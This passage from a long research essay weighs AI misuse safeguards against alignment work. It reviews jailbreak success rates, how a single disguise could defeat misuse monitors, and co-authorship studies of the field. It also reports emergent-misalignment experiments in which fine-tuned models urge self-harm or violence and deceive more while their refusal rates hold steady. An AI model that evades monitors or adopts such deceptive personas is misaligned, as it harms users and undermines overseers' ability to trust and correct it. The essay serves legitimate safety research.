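Christiano replied that he agreed with most of this and that some near-term applications might be top priorities for altruists, but he wanted people to know what his own research was for. ARC was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to detect when a model produces an answer for a different underlying reason than usual. ARC was concerned that an AI might learn to report what a human would say instead of what is true, or might behave well only while it believes that people are testing it. Preventing self-driving car crashes would be a bad reason to admire this work, because cars have more pressing problems and engineers can usually find out what a car ought to have perceived. Reviewers who wanted safer cars would also push ARC's research in the wrong direction.

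Casper doubted that a good method could find insidious faults but not ordinary ones, and he struggled to think of one. He wrote that any misaligned model behaves badly on some set of inputs. Another participant suggested a lie detector for models as a counterexample. It would do little for a self-driving car, which crashes because it cannot drive safely, not because it chooses to drive badly.

The exchange was mostly about cars, and its implications for misuse are different. Christiano allowed that adversarial testing and training, which expose a model to inputs designed to make it fail, were a more plausible example of research that helps both present and future systems. Much of the technical work on misuse consists of such testing and training.

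### The case for working on misuse

*Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (O'Gara, 2023) argued that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, that the models of the time did not reliably refuse to help, and that this would be hard to fix. Researchers had computed strings of gibberish that made models misbehave in 46.9% of attempts against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. Claude 2 was still vulnerable, because another attack, which got models to adopt a different persona, succeeded against it 61% of the time.

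Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on adversarial attacks, estimated that 90% of published defences were roughly useless. On a simple benchmark in which models sort small images into ten categories, the most robust models still misclassified three in ten when an attacker could make limited changes to the images. These figures date from 2023, and companies have since added more layers of defence. O'Gara thought adversarial robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety researchers' output, but that a field that might grow to 10,000 people would need more research directions than a small organization does.

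Ryan Greenblatt replied that a company might prevent catastrophic misuse without solving robustness at all. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which he mostly wrote, imagines a would-be bioterrorist who needs 100 answers from a model. Suppose the company's monitoring catches each dangerous query with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the person before the last answer is

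1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or 99.4%. If 200 people tried, one would probably succeed, so Greenblatt would have the company strengthen its monitoring or close the service once several serious investigations were open. The calculation also treats every query as a fresh chance to catch the user. Somebody who finds a disguise that fools the monitors once may fool them every time, and then 100 queries are hardly riskier than one. Greenblatt hopes that attackers will not find such a disguise, because the company will ban them before they have had much practice.

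O'Gara answered that unreliable automated monitors leave more work for human reviewers. If a subscriber sends 300 queries a month and a reviewer paid $5 an hour spends 15 seconds on each, the review costs $6.25 out of a $20 subscription. The two agreed that better robustness would help but disagreed about whether companies could manage without it.

Robustness may matter for alignment too. Developers train chatbots with the help of other models, such as reward models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR.AI, considers what happens if the system being trained learns to exploit weaknesses in these models. For example, a reward model that gives high scores to bad answers would teach the system to produce them. By the paper's own subjective ratings, many popular approaches to alignment run a high risk of such exploitation,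 and all of them run some risk. However, the attacker here is a model in training, which can make far more attempts than a criminal using a chatbot, so a defence that works against jailbreaks might not be enough.

Successful alignment could make misuse more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider a future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every cognitive task. A misaligned AI of this kind may seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned one will do what its operators want, and they may want to seize power themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think researchers could in principle improve alignment without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly increase it. They recommend work on robustness, governance, and AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI could do even if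 it were misaligned. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls a similar difficulty the "bad principal problem" and proposes keeping powerful aligned systems away from malicious actors.

This is a reason to work on misuse, but only partly a reason to work on chatbot safeguards. Classifiers and refusal training restrict a company's customers, while its leaders may be able to use a version of the model without these safeguards. If the company required approval to use that version, the safeguards would hinder a chief executive with bad intentions. Most of the protection would still have to come from security and governance.

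Safeguards also give researchers practice against real attacks, since users of a deployed system try things that nobody anticipated in the laboratory. When Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team to study jailbreaks, automated attacks and monitoring, it said that the monitoring would address both misuse and misalignment. It also said that the team would work closely with the people who run the company's safeguards and would quickly find out whether its solutions worked. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, so it is better evidence of what the company intended than of what the team has achieved.

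### The case against

Another Anthropic recruitment notice prompted most of the opposing arguments. In 2025 the new leader of its Safeguards team posted *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* on a forum that many safety researchers read. Anthropic had recently introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in case the model could help people acquire dangerous capabilities, and it needed machine learning experts to build classifiers and defend them against jailbreaks.

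A reader objected that most people who could do this job could do something better, such as work on misalignment, which the reader considered a greater risk and harder to solve. The reader also argued that safeguards on a company's own service would prevent only a small part of all misuse. They would not apply to stolen models or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the reader thought were 6 to 12 months behind the best. In the reader's view, most of the remaining risk came from other companies' models. Anthropic's safeguards would not cover those, but a discovery about misalignment might help several companies.

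The team's leader, who had come from Google DeepMind, agreed that alignment was very important but said that companies influence one another. The leader recalled that Anthropic's example had mattered to their own work at DeepMind. Anthropic also planned to keep publishing its research on safeguards. This is a fair answer for other careful companies, but it does not cover open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers and have no account to ban.

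A third participant thought the main reason to do safeguards work was that its technical methods and political experience would transfer to work on misalignment. This person thought it reasonable to expect substantial transfer, especially for someone who deliberately pursued it, but would still send most people to Anthropic's alignment science team by default. Greenblatt takes a similar view in the Redwood Research post. He considers most research on misuse through a company's service less leveraged than preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and he expects the solutions to the two problems to be mostly separate. But he thinks work on the kind of monitoring he describes transfers well to AI control.

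Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent misuse, whether or not safety researchers volunteer. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, in areas from financial scams to nuclear weapons. The Safeguards team's notice had not asked for previous experience in safety, so the company could recruit from the whole machine learning profession. If a safety researcher turned down one of these jobs, somebody nearly as good might take it, so the researcher might make little difference by accepting.

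The commercial argument is a good reason for safety researchers to leave content moderation to companies, but it is weaker for catastrophic misuse. An offensive answer embarrasses a company immediately, which gives it a strong reason to prevent the next one. A pandemic could do far more damage than a company is worth, and the company can lose no more than that, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing one.

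Companies also have a commercial reason to work on alignment, since a chatbot that does what its users want sells better. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* therefore recommends that institutions acting in the public interest support the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. An essay in Reboot complains that alignment research, despite its talk of extinction, is solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". The essay is mainly concerned with harms that AI causes now, so the suspicion that alignment research serves commercial ends is not limited to people who worry about superintelligence.

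People who do worry about superintelligence make a related charge, that their colleagues drift into product safety without noticing. A researcher who thinks extinction is the most important risk from AI may conclude that alignment is the most important thing to study, and that aligning today's models is the best way to learn how to align later ones. Each step is reasonable, but the researcher ends up testing and monitoring a commercial chatbot, much as the company's own staff would. The critics agree that this work is useful but object to funding it with philanthropic money meant for neglected problems. They also compare it to a charity that fears rogue self-driving cars and so makes current ones safer, which puts more of them on the road. A safer chatbot similarly attracts more customers, whose money pays for a more capable successor.

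Safety researchers who do the same work as a company's staff have not necessarily strayed from their field, because the lessons may still apply to later systems. One reason to doubt that they will is that people who build safeguards against misuse can learn from examples that humans have reliably checked. A biologist, for instance, can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody make a weapon. Nobody could check the work of an AI far more capable than any human in the same way.

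*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) generalizes the worry about speeding up AI. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and politicians understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it seems unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for problems that leaders do not understand. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. Catastrophic misuse fits his description of a legible problem well, since it is easy to see why a chatbot should not help with a bioweapon.

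One reader doubted that leaders hold back even when a problem is obvious. The reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders would deploy an unsafe system anyway, safeguards reduce the harm without speeding up deployment. Dai's argument works only when a company would have delayed deployment without safeguards. Claude Opus 4 may be an example, because Anthropic introduced the stricter protections under a policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities.

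### Whether a model can recognize misuse

Much misuse research aims to make models refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this cannot prevent most misuse, because an answer's safety depends on how someone uses it, and the model usually lacks that information.

Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. It reads like any other office email, and the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails. Student cheating presents the same difficulty, because a model cannot determine whether a question comes from homework.

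Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to bioweapons. They say that information on creating pathogens is already online, and that a terrorist's harder tasks are to obtain materials, grow the pathogen safely and spread it. Most questions about these tasks would be about general biology, so a model guaranteed never to help a terrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A model that never wrote anything false would not stop disinformation either, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak in any of these cases, so better adversarial robustness would not help.

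Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, and reciting memorized copyrighted text is a problem in any context. The essay originally listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether somebody has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the example but still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, because this would inconvenience users much less than blocking all emails.

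The correction suggests a more general rule than the essay's title does. When a model cannot tell malicious requests from harmless ones, it makes sense to refuse the whole category if the malicious ones would do more harm than the harmless ones would do good. For example, one in every million requests for advanced help with viruses might come from a terrorist. Refusing them all would be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than the other 999,999 answers would do good, which might be true if the harm were a pandemic. Giving known scientists separate access would mean that the refusals blocked less legitimate work.

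Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against most misuse outside the model, where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They want outside experts to attack models to learn what criminals can now do, since a developer has little reason to look for dangers it cannot remove. They also expect reviewing accounts afterwards to be far easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an account may contain hundreds of queries.

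Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a filter that checks each message in isolation, which will block innocent people and miss criminals who split up or disguise their requests. But the Safeguards team's notice already describes combining a user's prompt with the model's response and signals from the account, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Models may also have more context than they did in 2024. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the web page and collects the passwords has the whole scheme in its context.

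If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the most effective work on misuse may also be the least relevant to misalignment. A better email scanner would prevent a lot of fraud but wouldn't help researchers align a superintelligence. Monitoring accounts may be an exception because, as Ngo described, monitoring users overlaps with monitoring models.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on transfer. Suppose a year of a researcher's work on alignment is worth 10 units. A year of work on misuse is worth 6 units directly, plus a fraction t of the 10 units, because some of what the researcher learns also helps with alignment. Misuse work is then the better choice if

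6 + 10t > 10

which means that t must be greater than 0.4. If t is 0.2, the year on misuse is worth 8 units and the researcher should work on alignment. If t is 0.6, it is worth 12 and the researcher should work on misuse.

Several of the arguments above change the other numbers, and with them the amount of transfer that misuse work needs:

| Change to the invented figures | New comparison | Misuse work wins if |
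|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 10t > 10 | t > 0.4 |
| The company would have achieved 4 of the 6 direct units anyway | 2 + 10t > 10 | t > 0.8 |
| Safeguards speed up deployment, which costs 3 units | 3 + 10t > 10 | t > 0.7 |
| Progress on alignment makes misuse worse, which reduces its value from 10 to 7 | 6 + 7t > 7 | t > 0.14 |
| The researcher is 1.5 times as productive on misuse | 9 + 15t > 10 | t > 0.07 |

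The second row represents the commercial argument and the third Dai's. The fourth is based on Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument and on the assumption that any alignment progress from misuse work has the same drawback. The last row shows that a modest difference in talent can matter more than any of the general arguments, which is why the third participant in the hiring thread made an exception for people with a strong comparative advantage in safeguards.

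The right value of t depends on the project. It is probably close to zero for an email scanner and higher for a monitor that can watch both users and models. Researchers can measure part of t by experiment. The example also concerns one additional researcher, not the whole field. As more people join, the best alignment projects will fill up and the value of an additional year of alignment work will fall below 10. This is a reason to give robustness the small share that O'Gara proposed, even if alignment comes first.

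## What studies of published research show about the field's boundaries

If work on misuse and work on misalignment help each other, one might expect the same people to do both, or at least to write papers together. Two studies have used publication records to examine what researchers in the field work on and with whom. Neither was designed to measure how separate content moderation and alignment are, so their evidence on that question depends on how the papers were sorted.

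### How Roytburg and Miller sorted their papers

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialize in AI ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning. They then searched for papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. On a test set of 225 papers of known type, the search found 91% of the safety papers, with a false positive rate of 41%, and 80% of the ethics papers, with a false positive rate of 56%.

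They therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that matched the search and keep those mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked a sample of 120 decisions and agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

Each paper then received a score:

score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

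Papers that score 1 are classed as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that score 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609). An author's score combines the scores of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller's keywords split content moderation between safety and ethics. Their safety list includes jailbreaking, red teaming, safety filters and AI misuse, along with deception and power-seeking. Their ethics list includes content moderation, hate speech, deepfakes and misinformation, along with bias and worker surveillance. Toxicity is on neither printed list, but these contain only about 80 terms each, so the full lists may include it. A paper about a "safety filter" for "hate speech" would match one term from each list, score 0.5 and appear to bridge the two communities. If its abstract mentioned only hate speech, the same research would count as pure ethics.

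The instructions to the language model set a different boundary. Their example of a safety paper presents a new method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content. The model labelled each accepted paper as safety or ethics, but the scores use only the keywords. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily cause a paper on fairness to be classed as mixed.

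The study measures how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, and it classes most misuse research as safety. It cannot show how often people who try to prevent jailbreaks work with people who study deception by models, because it labels both groups as safety researchers.

### How separate the two groups are

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measure it as the share of co-author pairs in which both authors belong to the same group.

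Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla mostly write about safety, while Dev and Ella mostly write about ethics. The three safety authors have all written with one another, Dev has written with Ella, and Carla has written with Dev. Homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group, is 80% (four of five). Among links that involve a safety author, it is 75% (three of four), and among those that involve an ethics author, it is 50% (one of two). The total is higher than either group's figure because the link between Carla and Dev lowers both groups' figures but is counted only once in the total. If every pair were equally likely to collaborate, the expected homophily would be 40%, because four of the ten possible pairs are in the same group.

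The real network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Its homophily is 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. About half would be expected by chance, since the two groups have similar numbers of links. This is the study's main evidence for what Roytburg and Miller call a schism.

The description of the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" cannot be right. If Carla had written only pure safety papers, any paper she wrote with Dev would be a pure safety paper, so Dev could not have written only pure ethics papers. An author who has written only safety papers can therefore never have collaborated with one who has written only ethics papers, and homophily among such authors would be 100% by definition.

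The percentages leave no links for a third group, so the calculation must have assigned mixed authors to either ethics or safety, presumably whichever they leaned towards, though the paper doesn't describe this step. For every 100 links between two ethics authors, the 68.2% implies about 47 links between ethics and safety authors, and the 73.5% then implies about 129 links between two safety authors. Links within the same group therefore make up 229 of the 276, or 83%. The assignment affects 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%. An author needs only one mixed paper to be labelled mixed, so many of them may have only a slight interest in the other subject. Still, it is hard to call the two communities closed when half of their regular authors have used the vocabulary of both.

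Some of the homophily also comes from the method. When five people write a safety paper together, they gain ten links to one another, and all five become more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. Homophily would therefore be above chance even if every team chose its subject at random. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling breaks the connection between labels and links, so it does not correct for this effect.

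Their second network, which links papers that share an author, is a fairer test because each paper's label comes from its own abstract and title. Homophily there is 71.2%, and chance would again give about half. For safety papers it is only 46.5%, so more than half of the links involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper. That is still more separation than chance would produce, but people who write safety papers quite often write ethics papers too.

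### Whether a few people hold the groups together

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. In the example, Ana can reach Dev in two steps, through Carla. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

The shortfall in connections across groups is weaker evidence of the divide than it seems. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors are connected but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors are connected slightly more often to safety authors than to each other. If the group labels were shuffled, 21.5% of pairs within a group would be connected on average, but the real average is 19.3%. So pairs within groups also fall short, perhaps because the mixed authors are the best connected. At seven steps, the gap between pairs across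 groups and pairs within them shrinks to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

In the five-author network, every route from safety to ethics passes through Carla and Dev. Roytburg and Miller looked for similar connecting authors in published research and found that the best-connected 1% lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. They conclude that exchange between safety and ethics depends on a small elite, but the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration would therefore appear however one divided these authors, because a few prolific people connect everybody.

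They then removed the best-connected authors to see how fragile the connections were. With 100 removed, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, as it did in both comparison networks, one with shuffled labels and one with randomly rewired links. This is to be expected, because the top 1% of the 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, and probably all of them were among the 100 removed.

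The figures for the top 5% are more informative. After 200 removals, their share of the paths falls from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired links. On these figures, the real network's connectivity drops about as much as it does with shuffled labels and far less than with rewired links, although Roytburg and Miller write that it drops much faster than that of the comparison networks.

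### What 383 safety papers were about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed what AI safety papers study. They searched two large indexes of peer-reviewed research for papers that used a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They kept 383 after excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or were too specific to one application.

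They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The counts add up to more than 383 because some papers address several.

| Type of risk | Papers | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | Classifiers that fail on corrupted or mislabelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Models whose workings nobody can inspect |
| System misspecification | 66 | Wrong requirements, or models that are slow to retrain |
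| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | Agents whose goals differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | Agents that break rules while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | Inputs or training data designed to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distributions | 47 | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | Agents that modify themselves or resist correction |

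The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last row. About two-thirds of all the papers propose or test a concrete remedy, according to Kasirzadeh. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the evidence is reason to question the habit of associating AI safety mainly with existential risk, and they want researchers to see the field as a continuation of safety engineering in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

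The search terms contributed heavily to this result. "Robust" is a common term in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, and the largest category was noise and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which words appeared together in the abstracts and found four clusters. One consisted of work on classifiers, including older methods such as support vector machines and random forests. Another covered the safe control of agents, which draws on control theory.

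Requiring a safety motive partly defends the count, since a paper on noisy data had to connect its subject with safe AI to be included. But the researchers who wrote it may never have thought of themselves as members of a field called AI safety. Counting them as members already assumes something like the broad sense of the term, which the count is supposed to support.

The date of the search matters even more for chatbots, because the search closed on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and peer review and indexing take months. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training language models with human feedback appears as a leading example of work on control enforcement, but chatbots are otherwise marginal. Misuse is not one of the eight types, so research on jailbreaks would probably have gone under adversarial attacks, and research on hate speech has no obvious place.

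The review is good evidence that engineers were publishing a lot of safety-minded research on ordinary machine learning before 2024, which undercuts the claim that safety research has always been about extinction. It doesn't reliably show what share of the field each kind of research makes up today, and it provides almost no evidence about whether restricting a chatbot's content belongs in the field.

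### Research that these counts leave out

Both studies exclude most work that has not gone through peer review, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this leaves out a significant part of the field. Many researchers who worry about existential risk publish on preprint servers or on forums such as LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". According to the same article, safety researchers outside universities told David Krueger in 2023 that their reasons for not publishing through peer review were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

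Because of these omissions, the review of 383 papers probably understates how much of the field's work concerns existential risk. The study of co-authors may understate the divide, because the researchers least interested in outside collaborators are also the least likely to appear at the conferences it covers.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the AI safety community as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace those values to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

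One study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the field's forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads papers from the forums on how to make those models safer. On this account, people belong to the field because of their beliefs and connections as much as their subject. Such a student could go from worrying about extinction to working on a chatbot's refusals and remain in AI safety, while a content moderator who came from a social media company to do the same job might never be counted as part of the field.

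Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that had only recently come to public attention, and parts of their account are now out of date. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the subject has become very popular in computer science departments. The study deliberately excludes the AI ethics community, so it does not compare the two groups. The homophily figures suggest that ethics researchers are only slightly less inclined than safety researchers to keep to their own group.

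### Where maps of the field put misuse

Some researchers map the field by listing its research agendas and grouping them by topic. These maps show more directly than co-authorship networks whether their makers think misuse belongs in the field, and recent maps differ on this.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, publishes an annual review of technical AI safety. The third edition covers the year to November 2025 and lists about 800 papers, posts and other links under roughly 70 research agendas. Its compilers define AI safety as technical work to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects. This definition does not cover misuse, which is intentional, and the compilers list misuse among the subjects they exclude.

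Several of the review's agendas are largely about misuse. They include 18 works on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, 6 on safeguards such as classifiers, 5 on making openly released models harder to abuse, and 4 on filtering harmful or toxic text out of training data. The review's *Evals* (2025) page adds 6 papers on testing models for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. These 39 works are about 5% of the total, and some of the unlearning work has other purposes, such as protecting privacy. By comparison, the review lists 44 works on sparse coding, a single method for interpreting what happens inside models.

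These works appear because the compilers group research by technique. Their page *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) lists monitoring for misuse as one purpose of such defences and includes a paper on moderating content in several media. The main review connects the same defences to the problem of a superintelligence that fools its human supervisors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini used the term "gatekeeping" for requiring such a link to future systems. The safeguards page also estimates that more than 100 people work on these defences full time. Six publications are few for a group of that size, so counting papers may badly understate the amount of work on misuse.

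*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, covers the field more broadly. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, universities and government institutes. Casper, who led the writing with Mindermann, also argued against Christiano that near-term problems deserve attention. The report is limited to technical research on general-purpose AI, but it includes research on misuse. It sets priorities in seven policy areas, among them cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety and sexual images, mental health, and loss of control over AI. A consensus among so many people was likely to be inclusive, since each group could add its own concerns.

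The table compares how these two maps and the keyword lists treat five topics.

| Topic | Roytburg and Miller's keywords | Arb Research | Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by a model | Safety | Included | Priority |
| Help with biological weapons | Safety | Included, despite the rule on misuse | Priority |
| Sexual deepfakes | Ethics | No agenda of its own | Priority |
| Toxic text | On neither printed list | Included, under data filtering | No area of its own |
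| Bias | Ethics | No agenda of its own | No area of its own |

They agree only on deception and biological weapons. Content moderation has no settled place, and its different parts end up in different columns.

The academic survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into three layers: misuse, disinformation and value alignment in one, fairness and privacy in another, and robustness and security in the third. This places misuse closer to alignment than to bias, as the keyword lists do. The survey does not apply the scheme very consistently, though. Its table of earlier surveys marks the 2024 edition of the Arb Research review as missing the layer that contains value alignment, even though value alignment is that review's main subject.

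A topic can appear in a map of the field without needing much new research. Casper and Mindermann describe the science behind preventing sexual images of children and "nudification" (using AI to undress people in photographs) as comparatively mature. They think the main obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards that users cannot easily strip out of a model. Making such safeguards is still a research problem, and it is much the same problem for weapons. In both cases, the report recommends filtering training data and developing ways to remove a dangerous ability from an openly released model so that nobody can train it back in.

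## Experiments on whether training against harmful content makes models better aligned

Does training a model not to produce harmful content also make it less likely to deceive people or pursue aims of its own? The hypothetical researcher's choice between working on misuse and working on alignment depended on the answer. A clean test would train only one of two copies of a model to refuse harmful requests, then compare what both do when they could gain by cheating or sabotage. Most published experiments don't do this. Many train a model to behave badly, and most of those that train it to behave well teach something other than refusal.

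### How insecure code made a model malicious

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, by training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included instructions to users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money, and arguments for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

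*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an important control, in which the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The two sets of training data differed in the apparent intention of whoever wrote the answers, but their text was almost the same, so a content filter would have had little reason to treat them differently.

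The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money.

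To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable theme. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active when the model reads the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during its initial training, and that playing a character who gives bad advice makes it easier to produce the bad advice it is being trained on, but also leads it to adopt the character's other habits.

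The same feature is strongly active during jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found something similar in four openly available models. Training on bad behaviour strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small group of such internal directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to up to 45.4%.

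These results are good evidence that some misuse and some misalignment involve the same mechanisms in a model, which supports Ngo's claim that the two problems have much in common. They are weaker evidence that work on one will fix the other, because all of the experiments started with a well-behaved model and made it worse, and a model could go wrong in many ways that refusal training does nothing to prevent.

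### Whether refusal training protects a model

Wang and colleagues came close to directly testing whether training against harmful content makes models better aligned, using a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed refusals from this model's training data and rewarded it for answering every question. Before any bad training, it scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it did not show general malice. Training a model to answer everything therefore does not necessarily make it malicious.

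After fine-tuning on bad advice, the helpful-only model became about as misaligned as the safety-trained one, so Wang and colleagues concluded that safety training made no meaningful difference in this experiment. They got a different result when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, for wrong answers. The helpful-only versions became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers. Refusal training may therefore give some protection, depending on how the bad training is done.

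A model can also become misaligned without giving up its refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. The model began giving harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to a standard set of harmful requests did not change strongly. If refusing criminals and treating users well came from a single disposition, one would expect both to deteriorate.

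Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide a broader comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the subject of the training. If r is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, their measure is

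Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. A model that deceived in 50% of test cases before and 79% afterwards would score 0.58, because its rate rose by 29 points out of a possible 50.

The average change across all behaviours ranged from 0.565 in the most affected model to 0.001 in the least affected. The fine-tuning method reached only part of the least affected model's unusual architecture, which may be why it barely changed. Deception rose in every model, though only barely in that one. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose least, never by more than 0.176. Refusal rates hardly moved. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, deception rose by 0.583 while refusals became about four percentage points more common, so a company that tracked only refusals would have thought the model had become slightly safer.

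These figures have several weaknesses. Other language models did the scoring, each fine-tuning happened only once, and the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of the relevant tests, so a large Δ can correspond to a moderate increase. Some models also became less coherent. But only a large error would explain why deception and refusal changed so differently.

Emergent misalignment initially seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning that model on 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, which suggested that good behaviour spreads as easily as bad behaviour.

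Later work makes the repair look less impressive. Rao and colleagues also saw their model recover after only 40 good examples, but then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Their experiments used one model and mostly one subject. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that training a misaligned model on harmless data can hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it in place for prompts that resemble the original bad training data. A model might therefore do well on Wang and colleagues' 44 questions and still be misaligned in some situations.

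### Refusals in conversation and refusals in action

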